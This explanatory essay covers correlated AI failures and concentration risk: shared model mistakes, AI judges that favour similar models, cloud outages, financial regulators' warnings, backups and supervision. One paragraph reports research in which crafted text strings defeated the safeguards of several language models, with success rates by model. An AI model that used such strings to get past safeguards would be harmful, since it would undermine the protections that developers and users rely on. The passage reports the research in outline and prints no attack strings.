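### When models make the same mistake

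A second AI provider may keep a hospital running during an outage, but its model may misread the same scans as the first provider's. An outage is obvious, but people may not notice for months that several models share a fault.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers can each gain from using a more accurate algorithm and still end up worse off when they all use it. Suppose two firms want to hire one outstanding applicant, and each is equally likely to choose first. Each firm's own staff have a 40% chance of overlooking her, independently of the other firm. An algorithm has only a 20% chance of overlooking her, but if both firms use it, they overlook her in the same cases.

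| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 84% |
| One | 56% with the algorithm, 36% without | 92% |
| Both | 40% | 80% |

A firm improves its chances of hiring the candidate by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each is less likely to hire her than when both relied on their staff, and she is more likely to get no offer. She is most likely to get an offer when the firms use different methods. The numbers here are a simplified illustration. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this outcome can occur under fairly general conditions, but they did not show that it is common. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still be better for everyone.

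Rishi Bommasani and co-authors asked in 2022 whether sharing components makes AI systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems made independent mistakes. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of good applicants will be rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same system, all three will reject the same 10%, and the ratio will be 100. In the experiments, systems trained on the same data consistently had higher ratios. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, which depended partly on how developers adapted it.

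This also limits the protection customers get from being able to leave. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer can try another, but that won't help if the second employer's system makes the same mistake.

AI systems from different companies can make the same mistakes. In 2023 Connor Toups, Bommasani and others examined commercial systems that recognise speech, images and text. They found that every system available for a task failed on some of the same inputs. When one system improved, the number of these shared failures rarely fell, so the improvement mostly helped people whom a competitor already served correctly.

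Elliot Kim and co-authors compared more than 350 language models in 2025. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even across companies. Some agreement comes from the questions themselves, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

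Suppose a bank asks a model 10,000 questions, gets 200 wrong answers and uses a second model to check every answer. If the second model were wrong equally often but independently, it would be wrong on only about four of those 200 questions. If it is instead wrong on 100 of them and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60, the bank gets no warning about those 60. The second model is still useful because it exposes the other 140 errors, but the bank shouldn't treat agreement between two brands as proof that an answer is correct.

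Shared mistakes also make it harder to use AI to supervise AI. Shashwat Goel and co-authors found in 2025 that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A developer that uses another company's model to check its own may therefore miss the errors that both models make.

Competing models can share security weaknesses too. In 2023 Andy Zou and co-authors designed strings of text to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked in up to 88% of attempts against GPT-3.5 but only about 2% against Claude 2. Both models are long obsolete, but the gap suggests that developers who take different approaches to safety can give customers some protection.

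### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities worry about outages and shared errors because problems at one bank can spread to others. Gambacorta and Shreeti warn that reliance on the same data and models could amplify systemic risk during financial stress, as firms follow each other into the same trades. Suppose ten banks each sell $1 billion of a bond when their model predicts a loss, and the market can absorb $2 billion of sales a day without a sharp fall in price. A false prediction by one bank's model would have little effect on the price, but if all ten banks used that model, they would try to sell $10 billion and cause the price to fall sharply.

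The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few AI and cloud suppliers among the main risks of AI in a November 2024 report. The Bank of England gave a similar warning in April 2025 and was particularly concerned about services that firms couldn't quickly move to another provider. Difficulty switching providers can make an outage more dangerous, as well as weaken a customer's bargaining position.

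In a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named cloud providers accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud providers for AI systems. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of mentions in their category, and the top three data providers for 33%. Each mention counts equally, so a small trial has the same weight as a system that approves every loan.

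The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, extended the concern to other critical sectors. It warned that if hospitals, banks and others rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, one bug or weakness could disrupt them all at once. Cen and colleagues make the same point about chokepoints in the supply chain, which can turn a local problem into a widespread one.

None of these warnings is based on a financial crisis that AI has already caused. Shared outages have already happened several times, so the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for herding, which consists mostly of economic reasoning and laboratory measurements of similar errors.

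### Are large providers more reliable?

A large provider can afford spare data centres, round-the-clock engineers and specialist security teams. If it fails much less often than small providers, moving everyone to small ones could increase total disruption.

Suppose the large provider in the hospital example is down 0.3% of the time, while each of ten small, independent ones is down 1%. A hospital then loses its model for 26 hours a year with the large provider and 88 with a small one. But suppose the hospitals can cope with up to 20 of them losing their models at once, by sending scans to the others. With the small providers, outages exceed that limit for only about one hour a year, when three or more providers are down together. With the large provider, they exceed it for all 26 hours, because every customer is down at once. The large provider is therefore better unless the hospitals can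 share work.

There is little data on this. The 22 ChatGPT incidents lasted about 22.5 hours in total, or 0.26% of the year. Outage.Report's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* counts 13 incidents at Amazon's cloud over a similar period, totaling 42 hours, or 0.48%. The site relies partly on users' complaints, and an Amazon incident often affects only one region, so the figures don't mean that a typical Amazon customer had more downtime than a ChatGPT user. They also leave out small providers, which a comparison would need.

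The reliability of a large cloud provider can vary by region. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) cites outage records showing that Amazon's Northern Virginia region was nearly three times as unreliable in 2025 as its second-worst region. Northern Virginia is also Amazon's most popular region, so customers who choose it get more outages and share them with more organisations.

Individual security cases support both sides. In August 2023 attackers encrypted the servers and backups of CloudNordic, a small Danish hosting company, and most of its customers lost all the data they had stored there. A much larger provider with data centres in several countries would probably have kept a copy out of the attackers' reach. But the same summer, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government departments. A federal review board later called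 the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

A large provider's defences may well be better, but a successful attack on it also reaches more people. Suppose attackers break into a provider with 1,000 customers once in 50 years, and into each of 100 smaller providers, with ten customers apiece, once in ten years. On average, the large provider exposes 20 customers a year and the small ones expose 100, so each customer is five times safer with the large provider. But an attack on the large provider exposes all 1,000 customers at once. That could be worse if the harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it would if every hospital in a country lost its records in the same week.

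A better test would be to record outages and breaches at large and small providers in the same way for several years and count the customers each incident affected. Regulators could collect these figures through incident reporting, since providers have little reason to publish them in an easily comparable form.

### Backups, failover and supervision

A deployer can protect itself against outages by keeping a second provider. If its main model and an independent backup are each down 1% of the time, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each one's downtime comes from outages at a cloud they share, the deployer has no model for about 44 hours a year. The deployer therefore needs to know which clouds, data centres and network services its providers use, and providers often don't reveal this.

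Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help companies in other supply chains isolate and correct failures. A deployer can add some redundancy itself. For example, a hospital might keep an open-weight model on its own computers for urgent scans. The model would work during a cloud outage, though it might read some scans less accurately. The hospital would need hardware that sits idle most of the time and staff who know how to use the system.

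A backup is worth paying for only if outages are expensive. Haranas cites an estimate from New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, ChatGPT's 22.5 hours of downtime would cost a company about $42 million a year. A small deployer that loses $500 an hour would lose about $11,000, which might not cover the staff time needed to keep a second model tested. Many small deployers will therefore reasonably go without a backup, even if together they provide an important service.

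Failover, which means moving work to a backup automatically or by a planned procedure, also has to work when it is needed. If each of the 22 ChatGPT incidents lasted the average of about an hour, a deployer that took 40 minutes to notice a problem and switch would avoid only about a third of the downtime. The October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia stopped Amazon from launching new servers there, so a deployer that planned to start its backup servers in that region during the outage couldn't have done so. Backup servers need to be running before an outage, preferably in another region.

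People who improvise during an outage can create new risks. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that companies ask who had approved emergency changes to their network, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone had opened accounts "just for now" that were still active. The same questions apply to AI outages, since an employee who pastes patient records into an unapproved chatbot may do more damage than the outage.

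Deployers should therefore practise switching to the backup with real requests, and check its answers and permissions as well as whether it responds. A monthly test that moves 5% of requests to the backup would reveal expired passwords and changed model behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the backup could handle all the requests at once.

Concentration makes that last problem much harder to solve. Suppose two providers each handle 50 units of work and could each take on 20% more. If one fails, its 50 units move to a provider with room for 10. If ten providers each handle 10 units and could also take on 20% more, one failure moves 10 units to nine providers with room for 18 in total. Customers in a concentrated market may all have contracts with a backup provider and still overload it together, much as Microsoft's redirected traffic overwhelmed its healthy servers. Deployers could pay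 for guaranteed capacity, but then somebody has to keep expensive chips idle.

A single deployer can't see this problem because it doesn't know how many others have chosen the same backup, but a supervisor can find out. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let financial authorities oversee technology companies that are critical to banks and insurers. In November 2025 they listed the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can fine a company that obstructs them up to 1% of its average daily turnover each day for up to six months, which adds up to less than two days' turnover.

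The UK has had similar powers since the start of 2025, but the Treasury had not named any critical supplier when the Amazon outage disrupted several British banks that October. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why it hadn't named Amazon.

Supervisors can require a critical provider to introduce updates gradually, test them on the newest hardware and keep its regions separate, which would address several of the faults behind the outages since 2024. These requirements benefit every customer, including small ones that can't afford a backup. But supervision doesn't create a second supplier, and it may make banks more willing to rely on the first. Financial supervisors also aren't responsible for hospitals or schools that use the same model.

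An industry-wide exercise would test all these remedies together. A supervisor could tell every bank on the same day to assume its main AI provider will be unavailable for 24 hours and to move its essential work to its backup provider. The supervisor could then see how many banks had chosen the same backup, whether that provider could handle the extra demand, and which tasks staff could still do by hand.
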